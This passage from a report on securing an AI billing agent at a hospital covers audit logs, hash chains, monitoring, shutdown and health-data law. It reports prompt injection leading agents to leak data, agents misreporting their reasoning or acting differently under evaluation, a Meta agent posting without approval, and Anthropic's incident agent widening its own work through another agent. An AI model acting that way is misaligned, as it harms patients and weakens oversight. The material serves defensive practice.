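An agent's transcript contains its messages, tool calls and results, but it can omit the facts that determine whether an action was authorised. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded agent sessions through software that checks sequences of events. One rule required an approval before any payment. The recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, contained no approvals, so the software could only flag every action of a risky type. It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless sessions and 79.2% of harmless banking sessions.

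Those were research recordings, and commercial logs may be more complete. But the billing agent's transcript could easily have the same gap, because the manager approves the email in the harness, outside the model's conversation.

The agent's own account is even weaker evidence, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, especially after following a hostile note. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write each record and store the log where the agent cannot modify it. The harness should also record which lookup returned Alice's address. Kekatos and colleagues found that a check that relied on the source stated in the text failed almost completely once an attacker added a false line. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it fixed the problem.

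Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults such as reusing an old approval or losing a user's restriction when the agent shortened its notes. They detected 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% from the full records, with no false alarms in either case. The full records also let them identify the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but this fell to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, such as the link from the email to the account reads. They designed both the records and the faults, so the results are better evidence about which fields matter than about how many real problems a hospital would find.

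Transcripts are still worth keeping as additional evidence. Clinton reports that when Anthropic's incident agent unexpectedly asked another agent to write a fix, staff learned from its recorded reasoning how it had reached that decision.

### Tamper-evident logs

Someone who wants to hide a leak may try to alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and H is the hash function, the entry's hash is

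*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose entry 815 records that the agent emailed Bob, and someone later changes the recipient to Alice. The entry's hash would no longer match the copy stored in entry 816.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on an artificial log of 10,000 entries. They tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two, and measured how often each design detected the change.

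| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Sealed batches with published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected 90% of changes and missed only those to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. The figure therefore does not mean that a chain misses one in ten changes throughout the log. The gap is still serious, because an attacker may most want to change the last entry. Sealing closes it for completed batches by computing one hash over each batch of 100 entries, but the last entry in an unfinished batch would still be exposed.

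The final row covers an operator who shows different histories to different people. Each history is internally consistent, so an auditor can detect the deception only by comparing the history they were shown with a hash that the operator has already given to someone else. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. They consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is stored where nobody can overwrite it. The hospital could also have its logging system send Alice the latest hash every day, which would reveal no patient data.

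An outside copy matters because an attacker who controls the logging machine could change an entry and recompute every later hash. The attacker could also write false new entries, which no hash chain can detect.

### What a perfect log still misses

A log is complete only if every action passes through the software that writes it. If the agent's own program reaches the database by another route, the chain stays intact but has no entry for the access. The hospital can look for these gaps by comparing the agent's log with the database's. If the database's log has 412 reads and the agent's has 400, 12 reads bypassed the logging software.

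A leak through a permitted call is harder to find. Anthropic warns that when hostile text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Suppose the agent explains an odd balance in Alice's report by naming the psychiatric ward that issued the bill. If the ward's name came from billing data, the log entry for the email shows nothing wrong, because the recipient is Alice, the grant is valid and the manager approved the file. Someone has to open the report to find the problem, so the hospital should keep an exact copy of what it sent.

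### Baselines and volume limits

Live monitoring compares an agent's current activity with what is normal or allowed. A Microsoft service learns a baseline for each agent and flags access to unfamiliar resources or a sudden rise in sign-ins. But all its detections currently run offline, so they can help an investigation but may come too late to stop a leak.

A baseline has to account for when work normally happens. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's computer systems and attacks on them. Separate baselines for each identity, database table and hour of day detected 29 of 39 bulk data thefts without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour flagged nightly backups. The simulation assumed complete logs from every system, so these results are close to a best case.

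The billing agent would cause the same trouble as the backups, because it does almost nothing for weeks and then reads 400 accounts in a day. A year of work would also supply only 12 examples from which to learn what is normal. Fixed limits suit it better, since the hospital already knows what the job involves. Monitoring software could raise an alert if the agent:

- reads accounts on a day when no report is due;
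- opens the same account more than, say, five times;
- tries to send a second report in one month;
- makes any request that a rule blocks.

A blocked email to Bob does no harm, but it suggests that the agent is following instructions in hostile text and may try something else.

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether an action was authorised. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an agent on an employee's computer acts with that employee's rights, and that an ordinary script may do the same things. The monitor therefore needs a record of the agent's identity and the permissions it was granted, as well as its activity.

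Some alerts also come too late. In the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, a rule fired before the final harmful step in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that step in 17.7%, and never in the rest. For clear violations, such as a request to email Bob, software should pause the agent without waiting for someone to read the alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of intrusion detection systems. In the journal version, Axelsson (2000) compared this to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

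For a hospital example, suppose all its agents together make 100,000 tool calls a month and 10 of them leak data. Claude Code's classifier, with its false-alarm rate of 0.4%, caught 94.3% of synthetic data leaks in a test by Anthropic. If a monitor performed equally well at the hospital, the expected numbers would be

real alerts: 10 × 0.943 ≈ 9.4

false alarms: 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400

Only 2.3% of the alerts would be real, so staff would have to check about 14 alerts a day to find two or three leaks a week.

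| Monitor | Real alerts a month | False alarms a month | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.4 | 400 | 2.3% |
| Catches every leak | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| Has one-tenth the false-alarm rate | 9.4 | 40 | 19% |

Catching every leak barely changes the share of alerts that are real leaks, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it about eightfold. A hospital would have to measure its own rates, and it should match its response to the strength of the evidence. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to review, but automatically suspending an agent after every alert would interrupt legitimate work about 400 times a month.

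### When isolation hides the agent

The sandbox that contains an agent can also hide it from monitoring. Companies often install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for attacks. On a computer running Claude Cowork, that software can detect that the agent's virtual machine is running but cannot inspect what happens inside it. In May 2026, Anthropic addressed this by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledged was not the same as live monitoring.

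Administrators can now see more of what agents do. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live stream that includes each tool call and whether a person approved it, a person rejected it or an existing permission allowed it. Enterprise customers can also retrieve full session transcripts through a beta feature announced in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

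By default, the live stream omits prompts, responses and tool inputs, and administrators cannot turn these on for scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. If the hospital ran its monthly report as one of these tasks, the stream would show that a tool had run but not which address received the email, so the hospital would need the mail gateway's log as well. Anthropic also notes that event numbering restarts when a paused session resumes, so a repeated number is not a sign of tampering, and an auditor has to sort events by time first.

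### The log as a new store of patient data

Leaving content out of the stream protects privacy. A log containing the full text of every account the agent read would duplicate the patient records, and security staff with no right to see those records might be able to read it. In July, Clinton warned that Cowork's stream included prompts by default and advised companies to settle any privacy objections before turning it on. Current versions send prompts only if an administrator chooses to include them.

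Even without content, the stream includes error messages, users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders. If a folder were named after a patient, that name would therefore appear in the log.

The hospital can keep most log entries useful without readable patient data. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes. The same account always gets the same code, so an auditor can still follow it through the log. Without the secret key, nobody can hash all 50,000 account numbers and look for a match, as they could with an ordinary hash.

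Some investigations need the full text of log entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's content separately and build the hash chain from hashes of that content. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives only three keys. The hospital can later destroy keys to make the content unreadable, and the chain remains valid. However, each entry's key is derived from a batch key, and anyone who obtains the batch key can read every entry in that batch. To erase one entry, the hospital therefore has to re-encrypt whatever it wants to keep from the batch, then destroy both the entry's key and the batch key.

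Logs can also carry hostile text to other agents. After a security exercise, Anthropic staff posted a working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. A hospital that uses an agent to search its logs faces the same risk from any patient note copied into a log entry.

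### Stopping an agent

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it quickly. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which companies took an average of 67 days to contain an incident involving an insider. The billing agent could send its whole report to the wrong person within minutes.

Cowork has one switch that disables every user's connections to outside tools at once, including in active sessions. Administrators can also remove access from one group or block one tool from changing or sending anything. Clinton advises planning all three before an incident. If the broadest switch is the only option, staff may hesitate to use it on a doubtful alert because it would stop everyone's work.

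To cut off the billing agent, the hospital should first close the mail gateway so that no more data can leave. It can then revoke the agent's access to the database, end the running program and cancel next month's scheduled run. It needs all of these steps because ending the program may leave a valid credential behind, and a program whose credential has been revoked keeps running with the data it has already read.

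| Stage when the hospital acts | What revoking access achieves | What the hospital still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts not yet read | Blocks the reads | Test that the old credential no longer works |
| Accounts already read | Nothing for existing copies | Find copies in drafts, memory and other agents, then restrict or delete them |
| Report submitted to the mail service | Nothing by itself | Ask the service to cancel the message |
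| Report delivered to Alice | Nothing | Ask her to delete it and find out who else has seen it |

Staff should save a restricted copy of the agent's memory and drafts before deleting them, because these may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

One easily overlooked copy is the cache in which a server running a language model may store the results of processing earlier text to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a harness undid some of an agent's steps and removed the text from its conversation, but the cache remained. The discarded text still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. The problem arises only when a server keeps the same session open after the steps are undone, so the hospital should end the session rather than continue from an earlier point.

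### When nobody knows whether the report went out

Suppose the agent submits the report, the connection times out, and the hospital revokes the grant a minute later. Revoking the grant does not show whether Alice received the report, so the log should record the result as "unknown", not "failed".

What the hospital can do next depends on the mail service. Zhou and Zhang distinguish three abilities that a service may have:

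- **Cancelling a request** can stop a message that has not yet gone out.
- **Recognising duplicates** makes an authorised retry safe but may not reveal whether the first attempt succeeded.
- **Reporting the outcome** settles the question.

If the service has none of these abilities, the hospital should assume for privacy purposes that Alice has the report, but not for the audit, because she may still be waiting for it. Until someone asks Alice, the hospital should keep the log entry open and still count the attempt towards her one report a month.

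## Official guidance and data-protection law

Some controls on the billing agent are legal duties, while others are only advice. For example, US law requires a hospital to record activity in the systems that hold electronic patient data, but does not require a manager to approve each email. Advice can still matter in a legal dispute because privacy laws in the US and the EU require "appropriate" security without listing every measure. A regulator investigating a leak may therefore ask whether the hospital followed official recommendations.

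### Six cyber agencies on the risks of agents

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The advice is not binding, and its disclaimer tells readers not to treat it as legal advice. It sorts the risks of agentic AI into five kinds.

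| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation connects unvetted components or checks permissions only at the start | A support agent keeps relying on an old authorization after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component |
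| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys an attacker | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent's invented output becomes another agent's input |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why something happened | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and each has only part of the log |

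Many of the recommended measures are familiar, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. The agencies are stricter than most vendors about who may change an agent's limits. An agent should never alter its own privileges. It should delegate without specific approval only if the delegation expires and the system records the chain of grants. Any agent or key missing from a central register should get no access. A central service should recheck identity and permission on every request.

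The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, including sending data out of the network and deleting important records. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree first. This protects less when the agents are built on the same model, because they can make the same mistake or be misled by the same hostile text.

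The agencies also recommend widening access and autonomy in steps and reducing both after failures, but they set no thresholds like those in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that gaps in current tests make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Both warnings weaken the case for giving an agent more access or autonomy because it did well in a trial period.

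### Whether agents should handle sensitive records at all

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Using the billing agent on patient accounts goes against this advice, however narrow the agent's permissions are.

The guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. It also tells organisations never to give agents broad access, "especially to sensitive data", which implies that narrow access might be acceptable. Elsewhere it acknowledges that agents often hold a lot of sensitive information. The conclusion presents the agencies' caution as applying until security practices, tests and standards mature.

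NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post about the identity problems of agents, says that companies are deploying agents rapidly and lists customer service and enterprise security among the uses they can handle. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, assumes that some agents will process personal data. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) warns that both "irrational rejection" and uncritical acceptance of agents can do harm.

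The agencies have a good case for their position. Disclosure cannot be undone, prompt injection is still possible, and the harm would fall on patients who had no say in using the agent. The hospital may not need an agent for most of the work. The agencies advise considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, and an ordinary program could total 400 balances every month without reading any notes.

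The case for going ahead is that risk depends on more than how sensitive the data is. An agent that can reach only 400 accounts and write only to Alice can do less damage than a clerk who can open all 50,000 and email anyone. A ban may also push staff to use agents on their own computers, where the hospital would find them harder to detect and could not limit them in the same way.

The agencies' advice is most persuasive for the parts of a job that ordinary software can do. The hospital could have a fixed program compute the totals and give the agent only the accounts with unusual balances. In a month with three unusual balances, this would cut the agent's access from 400 accounts to three.

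### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is working on more detailed advice. Its concept paper of February 2026, by Booth and colleagues, proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Besides asking how to set least privilege for unpredictable work and how to treat aggregated data, the paper leaves these questions open:

- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or last only for one task?
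- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action and convey what it intends to do?
- How can a system link an agent's action to the person who authorised it?
- How can a log of actions and intentions be made tamper-proof?
- After a prompt injection succeeds, what limits the damage?

The project would start with agents inside an organisation, which controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It would therefore cover the hospital's billing agent, but not an agent that Alice might send to collect the report.

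The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held in November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, NIST's cyber security centre, has published a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's new name for AI.) The planned practice guide, with worked examples built from commercial products, is still some way off, as the centre has yet to produce a draft project description.

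NIST has published some advice in the meantime. Its August post draws on the responses and criticises five common practices: sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. It adds that approval prompts create a risk, because an agent that can ask its user for more information can also ask for a password, and could then impersonate the user. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it published a second post on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The hospital can use the token guidelines now, but NIST has no finished design for an agent.

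NIST's guidance does not bind private hospitals, but following it can benefit them legally. A 2021 US law requires the health department, when setting a penalty, to consider whether the hospital had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. These can include practices based on NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

### Purpose and necessity under the GDPR

If the hospital were in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to it. Two of the GDPR's principles are directly relevant to permissions. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it in ways that are incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what those purposes require. To use health data, the organisation must also meet one of a separate list of exceptions.

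Ordinary access control depends mainly on who requests a record, while purpose limitation depends on what the record will be used for. The difference matters for agents because, as the AEPD points out, one agent can take part in several kinds of processing. If the billing agent also sent payment reminders, it would need patients' phone numbers for that task but not for Alice's report. The hospital should therefore tie each permission to a purpose as well as to the agent.

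Data minimisation applies to what each account contains as well as how many accounts are used, so withholding the diagnosis column would help the hospital comply. The plan to upload all 50,000 accounts to a hosted service would be hard to defend if the hospital could produce an adequate report on its own machines. The GDPR also requires an organisation to process only necessary data by default, which is consistent with refusing access unless a rule allows it.

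How much access these tests allow depends on how narrowly the purpose is stated. "Prepare Alice's monthly report on the approved accounts" supports access to 400 accounts. A purpose as vague as "analyse billing", which might seem to support access to every account, is unlikely to count as specified and explicit.

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here the controller is the hospital. A company that hosts the model would normally be a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions under a contract. It would become a controller if it used the records for its own purposes, such as training a model without the hospital's instruction. The agent cannot be a controller or a processor because it is not a legal person. Alice would usually be a separate controller if she decides which data her audit needs.

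The AEPD's guide is advisory, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a Spanish hospital has good reason to follow it. According to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the guide calls for a specific analysis of who is controller and who is processor when an agent uses outside services, and for the controller to document where data flows. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent will often change the processing enough to require a new compliance check. A hospital's existing approval for its billing software may therefore not cover an agent doing the same job.

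The AEPD's guide lists shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor as a separate threat. The hospital could not answer a complaint simply by showing that the billing manager had clicked "approve". The guide suggests measures such as separating an agent's memory by task, setting strict retention periods and having a second person check the work.

### The "minimum necessary" rule in US health law

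In the US, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use or disclose to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit applies to billing and audits, but not to disclosures to another provider for treatment.

For internal access, the rule requires the hospital to identify which members of its workforce need patient information and which categories they need. This requirement was written for people, and an AI agent is not a member of the workforce. The general limit still applies when the hospital's agent opens an account, because the hospital is the one using the data. The separate Security Rule expressly covers access by software.

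For disclosures outside the hospital, the rule distinguishes routine from other cases:

| | Routine disclosure | Other disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What HIPAA requires | A standard procedure that limits what the hospital sends | An individual review against set criteria |
| Example | The usual monthly totals for Alice | Three patients' payment histories, which Alice needs to understand odd balances |

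Ordinary software can enforce the routine procedure by checking the report's columns and recipient. Someone at the hospital should review the payment histories. The hospital may rely on Alice's statement that she has asked for the minimum she needs, if doing so is reasonable.

Alice and any hosted service that receives the accounts count as business associates, HIPAA's term for outsiders who handle patient information while working for a hospital. The hospital needs a contract with each before it shares any patient information, and each has some direct legal duties. Permission to read the accounts therefore does not let the agent choose a new charting service halfway through the task, even a secure one.

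### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds logging and human oversight duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically, and the organisation using it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to do so, and must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

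These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Two law firm articles, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, explain which of the Act's dates changed.

| Part of the AI Act | When it applies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices, and duties for makers of general-purpose models | Since 2025 | Binding |
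| Duties to tell people about AI use | Generally from 2 August 2026 | Binding, with a limited exception |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment and access to essential services | From 2 December 2027 | Not yet binding |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | Not yet binding |

The billing agent would probably stay outside the high-risk class even after those dates, because totalling accounts for an auditor is not a listed use. That could change if the agent also scored patients' creditworthiness for payment plans or judged for a public authority whether someone qualifies for public healthcare, since both uses are listed. The GDPR already gives patients some protection against decisions that significantly affect them and are made solely by software, including a right to have a person step in where such decisions are allowed.

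### What the billing agent's hospital must do

| Question | Binding in the US | Binding in the EU | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The hospital, and its business associates for their own duties | The hospital as controller, and any processor for its own duties | Name an owner for the agent |
| Which accounts may it read? | The minimum reasonably necessary for the report | Those necessary for the stated purpose | None, if the hospital follows the six agencies literally |
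| What must the hospital record? | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient data | Its processing activities, and enough to show that it complies | Each tool call, its source data and every change of privilege |
| Must a person approve the email? | No general requirement | No general requirement | Yes, because it sends sensitive data out |

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a fixed number of accounts. The hospital has to be able to explain why the report needs those 400 accounts and no others, preferably in a short note written before the agent starts. The explanation is easy if Alice's audit covers a sample of 400, but it would be much weaker if staff approved 400 because that was the size of an old mailing list.

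The laws also leave the design of the log largely to the hospital. HIPAA does not prescribe fields such as the model version or a file's hash, and the GDPR does not generally require a log of every access. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank customer was entitled to know when and why the bank had consulted his data, though not automatically which employees had done so. A patient could ask the same about the billing agent, and the hospital would struggle to answer without a log.

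Official advice conflicts on how much to log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's prompts, memory and internal reasoning, while Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) suggests selective limits on logging and short retention. A hospital handling patient data in the EU has to start from data-protection law, under which a log that identifies patients is itself personal data. The hospital therefore needs a reason to keep each part of the log and a date for deleting it.

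Good records matter most after a mistake. Suppose the report goes to Bob. In the EU, the hospital would have 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify its data protection authority, unless harm to the patients was unlikely. In the US, the law presumes that an improper disclosure is a reportable breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify the health department within that time. It can report smaller breaches to the department after the end of the year, so it could wait to report a leak of the 400 approved accounts but not a leak of all 50,000.

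## Setting up and running access for one agent

The hospital can follow a procedure that begins with naming an owner and ends with shutting the agent down. One step is to record why the report needs the 400 approved accounts.

### From an owner to a list of actions

The hospital first names one person who answers for the agent. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, who thinks the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, and the head of security should own the limits and the means of stopping the agent. At the hospital, the owner would be the billing manager. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that at least 76% of their organisation's agents had a defined owner.

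The billing manager then writes the task in one sentence:

*Each month, total the approved patient accounts, list any balances that do not add up, and send the reviewed report to Alice.*

The sentence helps determine what access the agent needs. The agent has to list odd balances but not explain them, so it does not routinely need payment histories. It also does not need access to accounts outside the approved list. If someone later wants the agent to send payment reminders too, the sentence will no longer cover its work. Microsoft advises requiring fresh approval whenever the work changes this much.

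The next step is to list the data the agent will read and the actions it will take, including minor ones. Stanford University also tells its staff to find out where an agent's logs and outputs go and who can open them. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta said nobody had misused user data. If someone had listed "post on the forum" as an action beforehand, they might have required approval for it.

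### The billing agent's permission table

The billing agent and the reviewing agent each get their own service account. If they shared one, the database could not let one agent read account records and block the other from reading them.

The billing manager can now use the list to set limits on the agent's access. Microsoft recommends restricting each permission by resource, data type and operation. In the table below, the privacy officer is the person with authority over patient records.

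| Resource | Operation | Condition | Approver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month's list of approved accounts | Read | No changes to the list | Privacy officer, once per list | When the hospital files the report |
| The 400 accounts on the list | Read balances and dates | Codes replace names; no diagnoses or notes | Privacy officer, once per list | When the hospital files the report |
| Payment history for an odd balance | Read | The account is on the list, and the agent identifies the balance | Billing manager, for each account | End of the day |
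| Draft report | Create and edit | The draft stays in the hospital's workspace | Billing manager, once per report | When the hospital files the report |
| Draft report | Show to the reviewing agent | For review only; the reviewer cannot forward it | Billing manager, once per report | When the review ends |
| Mail gateway | Send the report to Alice | Confirmed address; reviewed file, unchanged since approval; one report a month | Billing manager, for each file | After one use, or at the end of the day |
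| Anything else | None | The system refuses the request | Privacy officer, who would have to add a row | Not applicable |

The expiry column matters because temporary access with no end date becomes permanent in practice, as Microsoft warns. The hospital could also make all the access in the table expire in June unless the billing manager and privacy officer renew it.

The table has no effect until software enforces it. The database enforces the first three rows, the workspace enforces the next two, and the mail gateway enforces the row on email. For the last row, all of these systems must refuse requests by default, and the network exit must block connections to other services.

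The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* tells staff not to let agents take any unsupervised action involving sensitive data. To follow that rule, the hospital would also have to run the report in working hours with a clerk watching, even while the agent was only reading. The clerk could stop a run that went wrong, but would spend time watching hundreds of routine reads that the database already limits.

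### Testing on false records

The hospital tests the limits on invented accounts before the agent sees a real one. Each permission needs at least one request that should succeed and one that should fail. The failures could include these:

- The agent requests an account outside the approved list, and the database should refuse.
- The agent asks the gateway to send the report to Bob, and the gateway should refuse.
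- Someone changes a figure after the manager has approved the file, and the gateway should reject the new version.
- Someone revokes the agent's credential halfway through a run, and the next read should fail.

Staff should plant hostile text in an invented payment record and also send these requests themselves, using the agent's test credentials. If the model ignores the planted text, the gateway never receives a request to email Bob, so the hospital doesn't find out whether the gateway would block it.

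A system that blocked everything would pass all four of the tests above, so the tests should also check for wrong refusals. They should include a complete report that reaches a test mailbox, with at least one odd balance for which the manager approves a payment history.

### A small start, regular reviews and retirement

According to Clinton, Anthropic usually enables an agent for a small group, watches the logs and then expands its use. The billing agent could begin with 20 real accounts while a clerk prepares the same report by hand. Comparing the two reports would reveal wrong totals and anything the agent included that the clerk left out. If several clerks will give the agent tasks, two could try it first. This expands the agent's use without adding a row to the table, unlike promotion through the levels of a trust framework.

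After three reports, the manager compares the table with the log. If the agent has never requested a payment history, the manager can delete that row and restore it later if the agent needs it. The manager should also check each permission the agent did use against the sentence describing its task, because agents sometimes pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

Without such reviews, access tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick to set up. When the work expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team adds write access, again broader than intended. Microsoft also recommends reviewing permissions in combination. Access to email, files or a ticketing system may look harmless on its own, but an agent with all three can combine information that nobody meant it to.

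The hospital should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool. When Alice's audit ends, it should cancel the scheduled runs, delete both service accounts and the gateway's rule, and clear the agent's memory and drafts. It should keep the logs and sent reports until their deletion dates. Someone should then try the old credentials to confirm they no longer work. Retiring an agent is easy to forget because an idle agent causes no visible trouble. A vendor's press release, Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), reports that these agents keep their credentials and connections.

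### Anthropic's four review questions

Clinton's security team asks four questions about any proposed agent:

1. **Untrusted content:** What does the agent read that an attacker could plausibly write or alter?
2. **Actions:** What can the agent do, and on whose behalf?
3. **Possible damage:** How much could it reach if it went wrong, and how serious would the result be?
4. **Observability:** Can staff tell the agent's actions from a user's, and do those actions appear in the security team's central monitoring system?

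The aim is to find conditions under which the team would approve the agent. Anthropic applied the questions to an agent that helps its engineers respond to production faults, and the hospital could apply them to the billing agent.

| Question | Anthropic's incident-response agent | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None, by Anthropic's assessment; it reads only the company's own logs and internal Slack | Payment histories, which may include text that patients wrote |
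| Actions | Read logs, post in Slack, create new documents | Read approved accounts, write a draft, email Alice after approval |
| Possible damage | Mildly sensitive log lines appear in a restricted Slack channel | The report gives Alice details about patients that she should not have |
| Observability | Every action reaches the monitoring system, so staff would notice a surprise within minutes | The database, harness and gateway each log their part |

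This method relies heavily on the first answer. Clinton writes that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is close to zero and the organisation should move quickly. That is too optimistic for patient records. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents disclosed protected details with no attacker involved, while carrying out ordinary requests for a fuller briefing. An agent can also misread a legitimate instruction. The hospital should therefore give the most weight to the possible damage and treat the absence of hostile text as only one reason to be less cautious.

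Anthropic's "none" is also debatable. Logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the web addresses they request, and Anthropic's staff once posted a working malicious prompt in Slack. Clinton claims that an injection would need an insider or a compromised account, but a reviewer would have to check what the logs contain before relying on that.

### What the incident-response agent did

Anthropic built the agent because responding to a fault involves a lot of routine work. The engineer on call has to open a channel, bring in the right people and keep a record while looking for the cause. The logs the agent could read contained no personal information, and the agent could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses.

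In November 2025, the agent's model was changed from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, while its permissions and instructions stayed the same. After the change, the agent asked another agent for a fix for the first time. It had used a stack trace, a record of what a program was doing when it failed, to find the cause of a fault. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that it had finished its assigned work and that the engineer had not arrived, and it considered fixing the fault itself.

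One agent could not change code, so it sent a Slack message to an agent that could. The second agent wrote the fix and uploaded it for a person to review.

The existing limits prevented most of the potential harm, since the second agent could propose code but not release it. In Clinton's view, the worst added risk was a proposed code change that included a line from the production logs. Staff could also see the exchange, which took place in a Slack channel. Anthropic was comfortable enough with the result to make such requests a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring them.

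But the limits did not stop the incident-response agent from starting a new kind of work. Anthropic's review had listed Slack messages among the things the agent could write, and the worst outcome it described was that a message might reveal log lines. A message could also prompt another agent to act, so permission to post in Slack gave the incident-response agent indirect access to whatever the other agent would do on request, including things the incident-response agent could not do itself.

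In the hospital's list of actions, the manager should also write, beside each recipient of the agent's messages, what that recipient can do. If the reviewing agent had its own mail tool, the billing agent could ask it to send the draft to Bob without using the gateway. The permission table bars the reviewing agent from forwarding the draft, but this rule is effective only if the hospital also withholds the mail tool from that agent.

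### What organisations usually do

Few organisations appear to work this carefully. Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026. In it, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

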